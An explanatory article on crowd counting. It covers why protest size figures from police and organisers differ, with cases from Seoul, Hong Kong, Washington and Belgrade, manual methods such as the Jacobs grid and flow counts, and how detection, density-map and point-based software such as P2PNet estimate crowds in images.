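# Automated Crowd Counting: Disputed Protest Numbers and the Monitoring of Assemblies

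## What does a crowd number mean, and why do people fight over it?

Automated crowd counting uses software to estimate how many people appear in a photograph, drone survey or live camera feed. Researchers and news organisations use it to check claims about the size of demonstrations, while police forces and governments use it to watch gatherings as they form. People argued about crowd numbers long before the software existed, partly because "the size of the crowd" can mean more than one thing.

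On 12 November 2016 protesters filled central Seoul to demand the removal of South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye. Police put the crowd at 260,000 and the organisers put it at a million, but they were trying to count different things, and both were reasonable things to count. According to Philstar's *Counting 1 million crowds at anti-president rallies in Seoul* (2016), the police wanted to know the largest number of people present at any one time, because they used that number to decide how many officers to send. The organisers wanted to count everyone who came at any point during the rally, including people who moved in and out of nearby subway stations and restaurants. Han Seon-beom, one of the organisers, conceded that their method was not scientific.

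### Peak and total attendance

The Seoul police were trying to measure peak attendance, the largest number of people present at one moment. The organisers were trying to measure total attendance, the number of different people who took part at any time during the event. The two are equal if everybody arrives for one speech and stays to the end, but total attendance is higher when people come and go.

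How far apart depends on how long people stay. Draw each participant as a horizontal bar as long as that person's stay, and stack the bars above a shared clock. A vertical line at any moment crosses one bar for each person then present. The area of all the bars is therefore the sum of everyone's stays, and it is also the headcount added up over the whole event, as Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) sets out. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

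total attendance = average number present × duration ÷ mean stay

This is a form of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. It is exact when the site is empty at the beginning and at the end, whether people arrive steadily or in waves. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* gives the example of a supermarket that is empty before it opens at 7 a.m. and after it closes at 11 p.m.

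Suppose a square holds a steady 10,000 people for six hours and the mean stay is two hours. That is 60,000 person-hours, which divided by two hours each gives 30,000 participants. A police force reporting 10,000 people present at any one time and an organiser reporting 30,000 participants in total would both be right.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the Seoul figures. The rallies ran from midday until late at night, say ten hours. The average number present cannot exceed the peak, so if both figures are correct, people stayed at most 2.6 hours on average, and probably much less, since the streets were not full all day. That is believable for a city-centre protest, but nobody had measured how long people stayed. Won Byung Mook, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, estimated that the people who came and left numbered three times the police figure, and told reporters that the method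 relied on assumptions rather than vetted data.

Mean stay is the hard part of the formula to measure. Schwarz's *Estimating attendance at non-ticketed non-gated events* describes an attempt at the 2014 Powell Street Festival, a free event in a Vancouver park. On the first day, volunteers counted heads at one, three and five o'clock, and their highest count was 3,252. They also asked roughly every fiftieth person they met when their party had arrived and planned to leave. Combining the counts with the answers gave an estimated total of 9,093, nearly three times the highest count, with a standard error of 877.

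Asking people in the crowd how long they will stay introduces a bias, because an interviewer is more likely to meet those who stay longest. Take the 30,000 participants above and suppose that half stay one hour and half stay three. The true mean is two hours. But at a typical moment three-quarters of the people in the square are staying three hours, so the average answer is two and a half hours, and the formula returns 24,000. Schwarz corrects for this by giving long stays less weight. With this weighting, a party planning to stay for one minute counts for an enormous number of people, so Schwarz discarded every party that planned to stay less than half an hour.

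The Seoul police made a similar choice for a different reason. The Korea Times (2016) reported that they left out people who stayed only a few minutes because the police did not think such people posed a threat. Any figure for total attendance depends on deciding whether somebody who stops for ten minutes on the way home took part.

### Density, marches and the missing reference count

Crowd density is the number of people per square metre. It is useful in disputes because people take up room, which limits how many can fit in a space. *How many were there when it mattered?* (Watson and Yip, 2011) gives the usual rule of thumb of about one person per square metre in a loose crowd, two in a solid one and four in a very dense one. Milad Haghani, a crowd researcher at the University of Melbourne, told the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (*How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*)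 that volunteers packing themselves as tightly as they could had briefly reached nine in one spot. Density reached ten in the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, in which 97 people died.

Watson and Yip applied this to a 2011 candlelight vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park, where organisers claimed 150,000 people and police 77,000. The area was about 42,000 square metres, so the organisers' figure needed more than three and a half people on every square metre of it. Watson and Yip judged the real density to be slightly under two, which put the crowd close to the police figure. (Multiplying occupied area by density in this way is the Jacobs method, the standard approach for standing crowds.)

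A march is harder to count than a standing crowd. Moving people need more space, and Watson and Yip describe a typical march as having a well-formed head and a ragged, spread-out tail. The first rows may have gone home before the last rows set off, so even if nobody drops out early, the peak crowd size can be well below the total turnout. Counters therefore often resort to a flow count, in which they count the people who pass a fixed line. Monocle's *Stand and be counted* followed a University of Hong Kong team doing this at one of the city's annual 1 July marches. The team estimated about 30,000, against 50,000 from the organisers and 9,800 from the police. Edward Tai, one of the counters, said the organisers reported everyone who took part during the march, while the police reported the maximum at a specific checkpoint at any one time.

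Nobody can say for certain which of the three estimates was most accurate, because there was no ground truth, meaning a reference count against which to judge them. A stadium has one because everyone passes through a turnstile. For a photograph, people can make one by marking every visible head by hand, and developers of counting software rely on references of this kind. But even a perfect count of a photograph is not ground truth for the demonstration, because it leaves out anyone who was behind a tree or around the corner, or who had already left.

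Researchers who study protest often have nothing better than official figures. *Far-right music events, protests, and violence*, a dataset covering Germany, takes its participant counts from government answers to parliamentary questions, and its compilers warn that these are estimates that have not been independently verified. Testing a new counting method against such figures would mostly show how closely it matched the authorities' estimates.

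### Who counts, and what they gain

Organisers want a high number and the targets of a protest want a low one (Choi-Fitzpatrick and Juskauskas, 2015, *Up in the Air*). *How many people participated in candlelight protests?* (Cho, Lim and Jang, 2022) notes that Korean organisers tend to count everyone who attends at any point, while police usually report the number present at the peak, so each side can choose the quantity that supports its case without making anything up.

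The police have a practical reason for their choice, since staffing depends on how many people are there at once. Even so, the organisers of the 2016 protests in Seoul accused the police of deliberately playing down the numbers and threatened to file charges, and the police stopped releasing estimates from 14 January 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *1 Million vs 150,000*. The dispute resurfaced on 7 December 2024, at a rally against a later president, Yoon Suk-yeol, when the organisers claimed a million and an unofficial police estimate was 150,000. In Washington, the US National Park Service put the 1995 Million Man March at 400,000, the march's leader, Louis Farrakhan, threatened to sue, and in 1996 Congress banned the service from publishing crowd estimates, as CJR's *How many really marched in Hong Kong?* (2019) recounts.

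Reporters need a figure by the evening and rarely have their own. Reuters and the BBC used the organisers' figure of 150,000 for the Victoria Park vigil. Watson and Yip suggest, a little mischievously, that a newspaper's choice between the rival figures may indicate its politics.

Academics have less at stake, and their counts offer some evidence on how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from exaggeration. That evidence does not favour the organisers. For Hong Kong's 2006 march, Watson, Yip and their colleagues estimated the total number of people who joined the route, not the peak. Their estimate was still closer to the police's figure than to the organisers', so definitions cannot explain why the organisers' figures over the years had been two to three times higher than the police's. At the march Monocle covered, however, the university's count fell almost exactly in the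 middle.

Some claims fail under any definition. Tommy Robinson, who organised the "Unite the Kingdom" march in London in September 2025, said repeatedly that three million people attended. Using a generous measure of the area and a density just under six people per square metre, Haghani calculated a ceiling of 150,000; a more realistic calculation gave 60,000 to 90,000. Turnover does not plausibly explain the difference. Even if 150,000 people were present at every moment of an eight-hour day, a total of three million would mean an average stay of 24 minutes.

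### Why size matters politically

A cause that looks popular can recruit more easily and is harder for the authorities to refuse. The best-known account of this is the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (2004), which describes a social movement as a sustained campaign that uses marches, petitions and similar actions to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober dress and the presence of clergy show worthiness, matching banners show unity, and turning out in bad weather shows commitment. Headcounts, signatures and full streets show numbers. Tilly sees these displays as resting on a claim to popular sovereignty, the idea that public affairs should depend on the consent of the governed. A headcount is therefore part of the protesters' argument, because it affects how much of "the people" they can claim to be. Ebbinghaus (2024), in *Decoupling social movements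 from modernity*, disputes Tilly's history more than his view of numbers, arguing that he dated the invention of the social movement far too late and that the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524–25 already met the criteria.

Tilly's account does not explain why a politician should believe the display. Lohmann (1993) offers an answer from game theory in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*. Marching takes time and effort, and one more marcher hardly changes the outcome, so turning out can reveal something about what a person privately knows or wants. But some extremists march whatever they know, to sway the leader, and moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home, so only the moderates who care enough to march provide real information. The leader in the model therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder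 passes a threshold.

A counting error can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose a leader expects 20,000 committed opponents to march in any case, and will change a policy if more than 10,000 others join them. If 25,000 people come and the leader hears the correct figure, the turnout is 5,000 above what the leader expected, and the policy stays. If the leader instead hears that 35,000 came, the excess appears to be 15,000, and the leader changes the policy. An overcount of 40 per cent has tripled the excess, which is the number that determines the decision. Had the leader expected only 5,000 committed opponents, a march of 16,000 would have been enough to change the policy.

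*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested whether politicians respond to the size of a protest. Its subjects were 269 Belgian politicians, most of them members of national or regional parliaments. Each watched two fictional television news reports, about a minute long, of a march for better treatment of asylum-seekers. The researchers randomly varied Tilly's four qualities, including size. In some versions the voice-over reported about 500 participants, fewer than expected, while in others it reported more than 5,000, more than expected, over aerial shots of a full street. The politicians then answered questions on scales from 0 to 10.

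The larger march raised the importance politicians gave the issue by 0.35 points, their agreement with the protesters by 0.28 and their willingness to act by 0.44. The protesters' unity had effects of about the same size. Their peaceful behaviour raised only agreement, and their commitment had no clear effect. Politicians of the left and right reacted to the size of the march in much the same way, whatever their earlier views on asylum.

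These are small shifts for a tenfold difference in turnout, and the politicians' existing opinions mattered far more. Every large march was also larger than expected, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of surprise, or Tilly's explanation from Lohmann's. It is decent evidence that crowd numbers influence politicians a little, but the viewers heard only one figure, which nobody disputed. The experiment did not test what happens when politicians hear 260,000 from one side and a million from the other, or when a third party corrects the figures. Other evidence is thin. Leuschner (2024) found only a few studies of how politicians react to different types of protest, and none that showed which protest actions work best.

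### Two uses for a machine count

People use automated counting to check public claims about crowd size, usually after the event, by running software over photographs, drone images or video of the route. They also use it to watch a gathering live, so that an operator can see how many people are in view and how tightly they are packed while there is still time to send officers or close a street.

The software is better suited to the second job. An image shows how many people are present at one moment, which is what the Seoul police wanted to know in 2016. The organisers claimed that a million people came and went over the whole day, which no single image can show.

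## How were crowds counted before computer vision, and why did the counts differ?

People counted crowds by hand before computer vision, and they still do. The Jacobs method and the flow count can both give decent estimates, but the Jacobs method depends on judging how tightly people are standing, and a flow count depends on knowing how many marchers never passed the counter.

### The Jacobs method

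In the 1960s Herbert Jacobs, a former newspaperman who lectured at the University of California, Berkeley, read a police estimate that 7,000 to 10,000 students had gathered in the plaza outside Sproul Hall. He doubted it. Time reported that he bought an enlarged aerial photograph, ruled it into one-inch squares and counted the heads with a magnifying glass. It took him four hours, and he found 2,804. *All the protestors fit to count* (Choi-Fitzpatrick, Juskauskas and Sabur, 2018) traces his method to the Free Speech Movement, a student campaign for political rights on campus that he watched from his office window, though popular retellings usually have him counting protests against the Vietnam War.

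Jacobs wanted a quicker way to count than with a magnifying glass. The plaza's surface was divided into 22-foot squares, so at later rallies he counted the students in a few squares and worked out how much ground each person took up. This ranged from 4 square feet in a tight crowd to 9.5 in a loose one, or about 2.7 and 1.1 people per square metre. The version of his method now in general use allows 10 square feet per person in a loose crowd, 4.5 in a dense one and 2.5 at the very front, which is close to the rule of one, two or four people per square metre.

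He also suggested a shortcut, which was to add the crowd's length and breadth in feet, then multiply by seven for a loose crowd or ten for a dense one. This works only for crowds about the size of those he studied, because a crowd's area grows much faster than the sum of its length and breadth. For a dense crowd filling a square 100 feet on each side, the shortcut gives 2,000 people, while allowing 4 square feet per person gives 2,500. For a square 1,000 feet on each side, the shortcut gives 20,000 and the area method gives 250,000.

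Choi-Fitzpatrick and Juskauskas describe the full method for drone photographs. The counter finds something of known length, such as a large vehicle, and uses it to work out how many pixels make ten metres. The counter then lays a grid of ten-metre squares over the image and judges each square. If a square holds fewer than a hundred or so people, the counter counts them one by one. Otherwise, a full square counts as 109 people if someone could walk through it easily, 238 if they could do so with some difficulty, and 435 if nobody could move. A partly filled square counts as a quarter, a half or three-quarters of that number. Ten full squares at the highest density, twenty at the middle density and eight half-full squares at the lowest would give 4,350 + 4,760 + 436, or 9,546 people.

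Most of the error comes from estimating the density. An avenue 1,000 metres long and 40 metres wide has an area of 40,000 square metres, which anyone can check on a map. A crowd covering the whole avenue would number 60,000 at 1.5 people per square metre and 160,000 at 4. Two counters could agree on where the crowd began and ended and still publish figures 100,000 apart.

Lovreglio and Haghani (2025) warn in *How do scientists estimate crowd sizes at public events* that even experienced observers struggle to tell two people per square metre from three or four. Observers also tend to settle on whole numbers, and they focus on the liveliest and most tightly packed part of the crowd, which makes the rest seem fuller than it is.

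Watson and Yip show that if the errors in area and density are independent and fairly small, the square of the relative error in the total is the sum of the squares of the other two. An error of 5 per cent in the area and 20 per cent in the density therefore gives an error of about 21 per cent in the total, and measuring the area perfectly would only reduce that to 20 per cent. They ask anyone who publishes such an estimate to include the area and density so that others can check them.

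### Flow counts and Hong Kong's 2004 march

A flow count avoids the need to estimate crowd density. Counters stand on a footbridge and click once for each person who walks underneath, usually for only part of the time. If they count 2,000 people in one minute out of every four, they estimate that 8,000 passed in those four minutes.

A count at a single checkpoint misses everyone who goes home before reaching it and everyone who joins after it. Moving the checkpoint closer to the start of the route captures more of the people who leave early but misses more of those who join late.

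Hong Kong's annual 1 July march shows how many people a checkpoint can miss. In 2003 a team from two of the city's universities counted about 260,000 people at one point on the route, but only 56 per cent of the marchers they later surveyed had passed it. They divided the count by that share and got a total of about 460,000. Paul Yip, a statistician at the University of Hong Kong, also counted the 2003 march and got 250,000, but he made no allowance for people who joined midway.

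He changed his method the following year. *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* (2004), a collection of translated press reports with commentary, includes his letter explaining the change. Three people counted independently at each of two stations, one in Causeway Bay near the start and one in Admiralty near the end. About 125,000 marchers passed the first station and 110,000 the second. At the second station, Yip's team asked more than 600 marchers whether they had walked past the Sogo department store, which stood near the first. Seventy-seven per cent had, so the other 23 per cent must have joined in between. Adding 23 per cent of the second count, or about 25,000 people, to the first count gave a total of about 150,000.

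That total missed people who left before the first station, joined after the second, or came and went between the two. Yip's team added 10 per cent for them, which brought the estimate to 165,000, plus or minus 25,000. The 10 per cent was a judgement based on how orderly the march had looked. This adjustment matters little to the dispute with the organisers, who claimed 530,000. Even if everyone counted at the second station had joined after the first, the two counts would have added up to only 235,000.

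The organisers overestimated the crowd's density, then multiplied the result by three. Lee Cheuk-yan, who helped plan the march, reasoned that each metre of the six-lane road could hold nearly 60 people, so the three-kilometre route could hold about 170,000. Because the walk took 90 minutes, he assumed the route could fill three times in five and a half hours. But Yip's team saw rows of only 20 to 30 people, and aerial photographs showed 72,000 people on the road at the busiest time. The road also narrowed from six lanes to three in the evening. Yip, who supported the march and took part in it, said he did not believe the organisers had exaggerated deliberately.

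At least six groups published estimates that month:

| Who counted | How | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Road capacity, filled three times | 530,000 |
| Police | Road capacity | 200,000 |
| Chan So-kuen and colleagues | One checkpoint and a telephone survey | 180,000–210,000 |
| *Ming Pao* newspaper | Aerial photographs | 192,000 |
| Yip's team | Two checkpoints and interviews | 140,000–190,000 |
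| John Bacon-Shone | One checkpoint, on video | 105,000–120,000 |

Bacon-Shone, also at the University of Hong Kong, slowly played back video of Admiralty and counted 112,000 people, almost the same number that Yip's team had counted there by eye. His estimate is lower than Yip's because he did not adjust his count for people who had already left.

The counts did not agree at every checkpoint. Chan, a statistician at the same university, put six people with hand clickers on a bridge at Arsenal Street, one for each lane, and they counted 149,000 people. Arsenal Street is a short walk from Yip's second station. Either tens of thousands of people left the march between the two points, or careful manual counts can differ by about a third.

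Another part of *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* explains that Chan's telephone survey introduced a further error. Of the 231 people who said they had marched, 77.4 per cent had passed the bridge. In a sample this small, chance alone could move that share by five points either way, enough to produce the whole published range of 180,000 to 210,000. The survey interviewed 3,512 adults, so scaling the 231 up to the city's adult population would give 362,000 marchers, far more than the footbridge count could support. Some people may have said they marched when they hadn't, or marchers may have been more willing to answer the phone.

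### The Million Man March

On 16 October 1995, the Nation of Islam, led by Louis Farrakhan, gathered Black men on the National Mall in Washington for the Million Man March, which was named for its attendance target. The organisers said that 1.5 to 2 million people came, while the National Park Service put the number at 400,000.

A former Park Service spokesman told NPR that at the time of Farrakhan's main speech the agency had used its normal method, laying a grid over aerial photographs and estimating the density of each square (Michigan Public, *The surprising reason why the Park Service won't count folks*, 2025). The geologist Farouk El-Baz, who led a recount at Boston University, writes in *Remote Sensing, Controversy and the Million Man March* that officials gave him a messier account, in which the police had worked from enlarged stills of a helicopter video, the number of parked buses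 and the extra passengers on the Metro. The helicopter could not fly directly over the crowd, so it filmed at a slant, and trees and museum buildings hid large areas. It also made no photographic run between 11.30 a.m. and 3 p.m., although the organisers put the peak at about one o'clock.

El-Baz's team first worked overnight from ten scanned photographs and announced 878,587 people on breakfast television, with an error margin of 25 per cent. The range was therefore roughly 659,000 to 1.1 million, which makes the last few digits of the estimate meaningless. (Accounts differ on who asked for the study. The Spokesman-Review reported that week that the ABC television network had commissioned it, while NPR later named Farrakhan and his supporters.)

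The Park Service then gave El-Baz the original negatives, and he recounted the crowd. His team chose twelve photographs and matched about 40 landmarks in each, such as road junctions and the corners of buildings, to a vertical map of the Mall to correct for the slant. Where they could make out individuals, they tagged each one, counting 3,644 at the Washington Monument. Elsewhere they sorted the crowd into density classes and multiplied by area. The new total was 837,214, with a margin of error of 20 per cent, or about 670,000 to just over a million.

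The recount shows convincingly that the official photographs were poor, but its own figure is less certain because it depends on El-Baz's choice of density. He drew a square metre on the laboratory floor, saw how many people could fit inside, and settled on six for the most crowded areas. The Park Police allowed 3 to 5 square feet per person, or 2.2 to 3.6 people per square metre. Scaling all of El-Baz's densities down to match would reduce his total to between 300,000 and 500,000, a range that includes the official figure, but this would overcorrect, since he had already used much lower densities for the thinner parts of the crowd. The close agreement between his two counts is weak evidence that either was right, because both assumed six people per square metre in the most crowded areas.

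After meeting El-Baz, the Park Service signed a statement that its estimate of 400,000 could "no longer be considered final". But it never withdrew the figure, and Watson and Yip report that other statisticians have supported it. PBS notes that Farrakhan never filed the lawsuit he had threatened.

Congress ended the official counts through the budget, two decades after asking for them. Jason Alderman, a young aide to Representative Sidney Yates, was working on the Interior Department's spending bill for 1997 and, with Yates's approval, added a paragraph that appears in a U.S. House of Representatives committee report. In it, the committee provided no money for counting crowds on federal property in Washington and told organisers who wanted an estimate to hire a private firm. This was guidance attached to a bill, much milder than the ban that later accounts describe, but the Park Service treated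 it as binding.

Without an official count, the agency has had to use other organizations' estimates. After Barack Obama's first inauguration in 2009, the Park Service cited the restriction, declined to make an estimate, and said it would use the *Washington Post*'s figure of 1.8 million. *Post-Inauguration Facts and Figures from the NPS* (National Parks Traveler, 2009) reprints the statement. Other analysts who used the same images as the *Post* estimated closer to one million.

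### The 2017 inauguration

Donald Trump said the crowd at his first inauguration, on 20 January 2017, "looked like a million, million and a half people". His press secretary, Sean Spicer, called it the largest audience ever to witness an inauguration. No official count existed to check either claim against, but the *New York Times* had hired two crowd scientists from Manchester Metropolitan University, Keith Still and Marcel Altenburg, to follow the event live.

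Analysts estimating the crowd at Trump's inauguration watched seven broadcast feeds, checked Metro passenger data, and compared a picture taken from the Washington Monument with one taken from the same position in 2009. In *I am the scholar caught in Trump inauguration crowd controversy*, Still (2017) recalls sending the two pictures to a newspaper at 11.15 a.m. and concluding that the crowd would be about a third of the size of Obama's. He also suggests that Trump could have honestly believed the Mall was full, because a speaker on the podium looks across the crowd at a low angle and the heads in front hide the gaps behind.

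Comparing the crowds in two photographs of the same place is easier than counting either one. An observer who overestimates density by 30 per cent in both pictures gets both totals wrong but the ratio right. Finding the actual number still requires estimates of density and area. A third of Obama's crowd would be about 330,000 if one million people came in 2009, and 600,000 if 1.8 million did. Still and Altenburg directly estimated that about 160,000 people were on the Mall in the hour before Trump took the oath (Krieger, 2017, *Making crowd estimates is a mix of science, statistics, computer analysis*). The size of Trump's crowd is therefore uncertain by a factor of three or more, but all of these estimates are well below a million and smaller than Obama's crowd.

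The comparison is open to the fair objection that people may still have been arriving when the first image was taken. However, Still and Altenburg kept watching until the ceremony, and the Park Service's own pictures, released that March after Freedom of Information Act requests, also show a far larger crowd in 2009. The official pictures have no time stamps, according to the Associated Press' *Park Service releases inaugural pictures*. After Trump complained to the agency, some were also edited to make his crowd look bigger, according to documents that The Independent described.

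Image counts by separate teams have agreed quite well at other events on the same ground. For the Women's March in Washington, the day after the inauguration, Still and Altenburg estimated at least 470,000, and a separate photographic count published by WRVO (2017) gave about 440,000. At the March for Our Lives, a gun-control rally in 2018, organisers claimed 850,000. The Washington Times (2018) reported two image-based estimates, about 203,000 at the peak and about 180,000. Separate teams can make the same errors, but these two estimates differed by only about 10 per cent, much less than either differed from the organisers' claim.

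### Sydney and Belgrade

On 3 August 2025 a march in support of Gaza crossed the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Police estimated the crowd at about 90,000, and the organisers at up to 300,000. Lovreglio and Haghani, writing within days, gave no figure and cautioned against assuming that either side was lying. People arrive and leave throughout a march, so two honest counts taken half an hour apart can differ widely. Turnover could explain the whole gap only if the average marcher stayed for less than a third of the event.

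The same defence works less well in Serbia. On 15 March 2025 opponents of President Aleksandar Vučić held what was probably the largest protest in Belgrade's history. The Interior Ministry estimated 107,000 people, while the Archive of Public Gatherings, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in counting protesters, estimated between 275,000 and 325,000, as DW reported. In a statement quoted in Vreme's *Arhiv javnih skupova* (2025), the Archive said its range was so wide because the crowd was huge and kept moving, and because the situation was unclear in some districts, especially New Belgrade. *More than 100,000 protestors rally in Belgrade against Serbia's president and government* (Gec and Stojanovic, 2025) reports that the police figure was for the peak, so turnover could explain some of the difference.

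Counting only the peak cannot explain the Serbian interior ministry's figure for a rally for the ruling party that November. That method makes a figure smaller, so a ministry that used it consistently would have undercounted the ruling party's rally as well. The ministry reported 47,500 people outside the National Assembly. Kosanović (2025), in *Serbian Ministry of Interior Claims That Nearly 50,000 People Attended the Gathering*, measured the space with mapping software, subtracted the area under some large empty tents, and found room for about 12,000 at two people per square metre. Fitting 47,500 into the same space would take nearly eight per square metre, close to the density of a fatal crush.

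The gap has since widened. The Archive estimated that 180,000 to 190,000 people attended a student-led rally in May 2026, while the ministry estimated about 34,000, according to European Western Balkans' *Second largest protest in Serbian history held on Saturday* (2026). The ministry's estimates are also hard to check. The anti-corruption group Transparency Serbia (2025) asked the ministry for the documents behind its estimate for a rally on 12 April 2025, and the ministry replied that it had none.

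### Adding up a nationwide total

No single photograph can capture a protest held in hundreds of towns at once, so a nationwide total is a sum of local reports. Whoever compiles the total must decide which reports to believe.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of the political scientists Jeremy Pressman and Erica Chenoweth, began with the Women's March of January 2017. They collected the lowest and highest credible figures they could find for each town and added up the low and high figures separately. Krieger reports that two days after the march, their total for the United States ranged from 3.16 to 4.68 million. Some entries, such as a group of 11 in Beaufort, North Carolina, had no source except the marchers themselves.

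Small entries like that hardly affect the total, but a single large city can change it substantially. In Los Angeles the organisers claimed 750,000, while the police said only that attendance was "well past" 100,000. Using one figure instead of the other changes the national total by 650,000, more than 40 per cent of the gap between Pressman and Chenoweth's low and high totals. The news site FiveThirtyEight made its own tally of 3.2 million and noted that this was lower than totals that took organisers' estimates at face value (DCist reprinted its explanation).

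Adding up many local counts reduces random errors but not a bias that the counts share. Suppose a thousand towns hold marches of equal size, and each local count is wrong by about 30 per cent, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, and the national total is wrong by about 1 per cent. But if every count comes from an organiser who adds 30 per cent, the total is 30 per cent too high, however many towns are included.

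This matters for the No Kings protests, the nationwide demonstrations against Trump's second presidency. The organisers said that nearly seven million people took part in October 2025, while the data journalist G. Elliott Morris estimated between 5 and 6.5 million. The widely cited figure for March 2026, eight million, also comes from the organisers. Comparing the organisers' two figures suggests growth of about 14 per cent, if they counted the same way both times. Comparing the eight million with Morris's range would suggest growth of between 23 and 60 per cent, but some of that would come only from switching to a source that gives higher estimates.

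## How does software count people in an image?

Counting software uses the same two approaches as Herbert Jacobs's counts at Berkeley. Some programs try to find every person in an image, while others estimate how many people are in each part of it without locating individuals.

### Detection

The first programs looked for people one at a time. *A Survey of Recent Advances in CNN-based Single Image Crowd Counting* (Sindagi and Patel, 2017) describes their usual design, in which a window slides across the image and a classifier trained on example pictures scores how closely the contents resemble a person. People far from the camera look smaller, so the program repeats the search at several sizes. It then draws a box round each high-scoring place and counts the boxes.

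The program usually draws several overlapping boxes around one person, so it keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set limit. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 0.45 when running a modern detector on video of the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Two side-by-side boxes of the same size exceed that limit when their centres are less than about 38 per cent of a box's width apart. At that distance the program cannot distinguish two people from one person with two boxes, and it deletes one of the boxes.

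Detectors also fail when too little of a body is visible. Marchers walk close together and carry signs and umbrellas, as Chow, Yip and Wong (2023) point out in *An integrated framework of mobile crowd estimation*. Researchers responded by training detectors on heads and shoulders alone, which handled overlapping bodies better but still failed in very dense crowds. On eight of the nine Hajj videos, the detector's boxes added up to 28 per cent of the human annotators' count. On the ninth, which had about 1,700 people in each frame, it found almost nobody.

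### Density maps

Other researchers measured properties of the whole image, such as its texture and the number of edges, instead of looking for individuals. They then fitted a formula that turned those measurements into a headcount. This technique, called regression, can work when bodies overlap because a packed crowd has a recognisable texture even where no single person is clearly visible. But it produces only a total and doesn't show where the people are. In 2010 Victor Lempitsky and Andrew Zisserman proposed estimating a density for every pixel, so that adding up the densities in any region would give the number of people there.

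To train such a program, people first put a dot on every head in a set of photographs. Dots take less work than boxes and give more information than a total count, according to *Revisiting Crowd Counting* (Khan, Menouar and Hamila, 2022). However, a map of single dots is a poor training target because almost every pixel in it is zero. Annotators also place the dots inconsistently. *CrowdNet* (Boominathan, Kruthiventi and Babu, 2016) notes that some click on the forehead and others on the middle of the face.

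The solution is to blur each dot into a small bump whose values add up to one. The density at pixel x is then:

D(x) = G(x − x₁) + G(x − x₂) + … + G(x − x_N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the positions of the N annotated heads, and G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump centred on each. The values in each bump add up to one, so those in the whole map add up to N.

Suppose a strip of six pixels has heads on the third and fourth, each marked by a dot with a value of 1. A blur leaves half of each dot's value in place and moves a quarter to each neighboring pixel. The first head becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Adding them pixel by pixel gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0, which sums to 2, the number of people in the strip.

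A neural network then learns to produce this map from the photograph alone. Marsden, McGuinness and colleagues (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Crowd Counting On Highly Congested Scenes*, trained their network to reduce the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and correct values at every pixel. If the trained network gives 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0 for the six-pixel strip, its count is the sum of those values, 1.9, and nobody has to decide which pixels belong to which person.

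The spread of the bump matters because heads near the camera cover more pixels. Marsden and colleagues followed an earlier rule that sets the spread at 0.3 times the average distance to the five nearest heads. An average distance of 40 pixels gives a spread of 12 pixels, and an average of 5 pixels gives 1.5. Other developers use the same spread for the whole image. Khan and colleagues found that studies had used different spreads on the same photographs, which suggests that developers tune the reference map to suit their network.

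Perspective is a problem for the network as well as for the reference map. A person in the foreground may have a visible face and body, while someone at the back is a blob a few pixels wide. Boominathan and colleagues combined a deep network that recognised faces and bodies with a shallow one that recognised blobs. Marsden and colleagues ran one network on the photograph at full size and at 80 per cent, and averaged the two counts.

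Density maps became the dominant method for dense crowds, but they have two drawbacks. Small errors in empty areas add up. If a network assigns 0.0001 of a person to each of a million pixels of road and sky, it adds 100 nonexistent people to the count. The map also loses individual positions, as Abousamra, Hoai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Localization in the Crowd with Topological Constraints*. In the six-pixel strip, the two heads have already merged into one flat-topped bump. Somebody who doubts the count can see which areas the map shows as crowded, but cannot check the map person by person for mistakes.

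### P2PNet and point-based models

A point-based model marks each head with one point and counts the points, so a sceptic can print the points over the photograph and check them. Song and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known such model, P2PNet, in *Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds*. They wanted to avoid blurred maps and boxes because annotators had provided only dots.

P2PNet first produces far more points than there are people, because every head needs at least one point of its own. It divides the image into squares of eight by eight pixels and puts four reference points in each. For every reference point, the network outputs a shift, which moves the point towards a nearby head, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the shifted point lies on a person. These shifted points are called proposals. An image of 1,024 by 768 pixels has 12,288 squares and therefore 49,152 proposals.

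During training, the program has to work out which proposal should stand for which annotated head. It gives every possible pair a cost:

cost = 0.05 × distance in pixels − confidence

Suppose one proposal is 4 pixels from a head with confidence 0.6, and another is 2 pixels away with confidence 0.3. Their costs are −0.4 and −0.2, so the head is matched to the first proposal, which has the lower cost even though it is farther away. Moving a proposal 20 pixels closer lowers its cost as much as raising its confidence from 0 to 1.

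The program then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the lowest total cost in which every head has exactly one proposal and no proposal is paired with two heads. This one-to-one rule makes the points countable. For example, two heads might be 13 pixels apart, with one proposal 4 pixels to the left of the first head and another between the heads, 6 pixels from the first and 7 from the second. If each proposal went to its nearest head, both would go to the first, and the network would learn to mark one person twice and the other not at all. One-to-one matching pairs the left-hand proposal with the first head and the middle one with the second, for a total distance of 11 pixels, compared with 23 if they were swapped.

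Once the heads have their proposals, the program calculates how wrong the network was:

classification loss = −(1/M) × [sum of log(c) over matched proposals + 0.5 × sum of log(1 − c) over unmatched proposals]

location loss = (1/N) × sum of squared distances between matched proposals and their heads

total loss = classification loss + 0.0002 × location loss

M is the number of proposals, N is the number of annotated heads and c is a proposal's confidence. The classification loss pushes the confidence of matched proposals towards 1 and that of the rest towards 0. Before division by M, an unmatched proposal with a confidence of 0.9 adds about 1.15 to the loss, while one with a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.05. A second proposal on the same head is unmatched, so training lowers its confidence even if its position is perfect.

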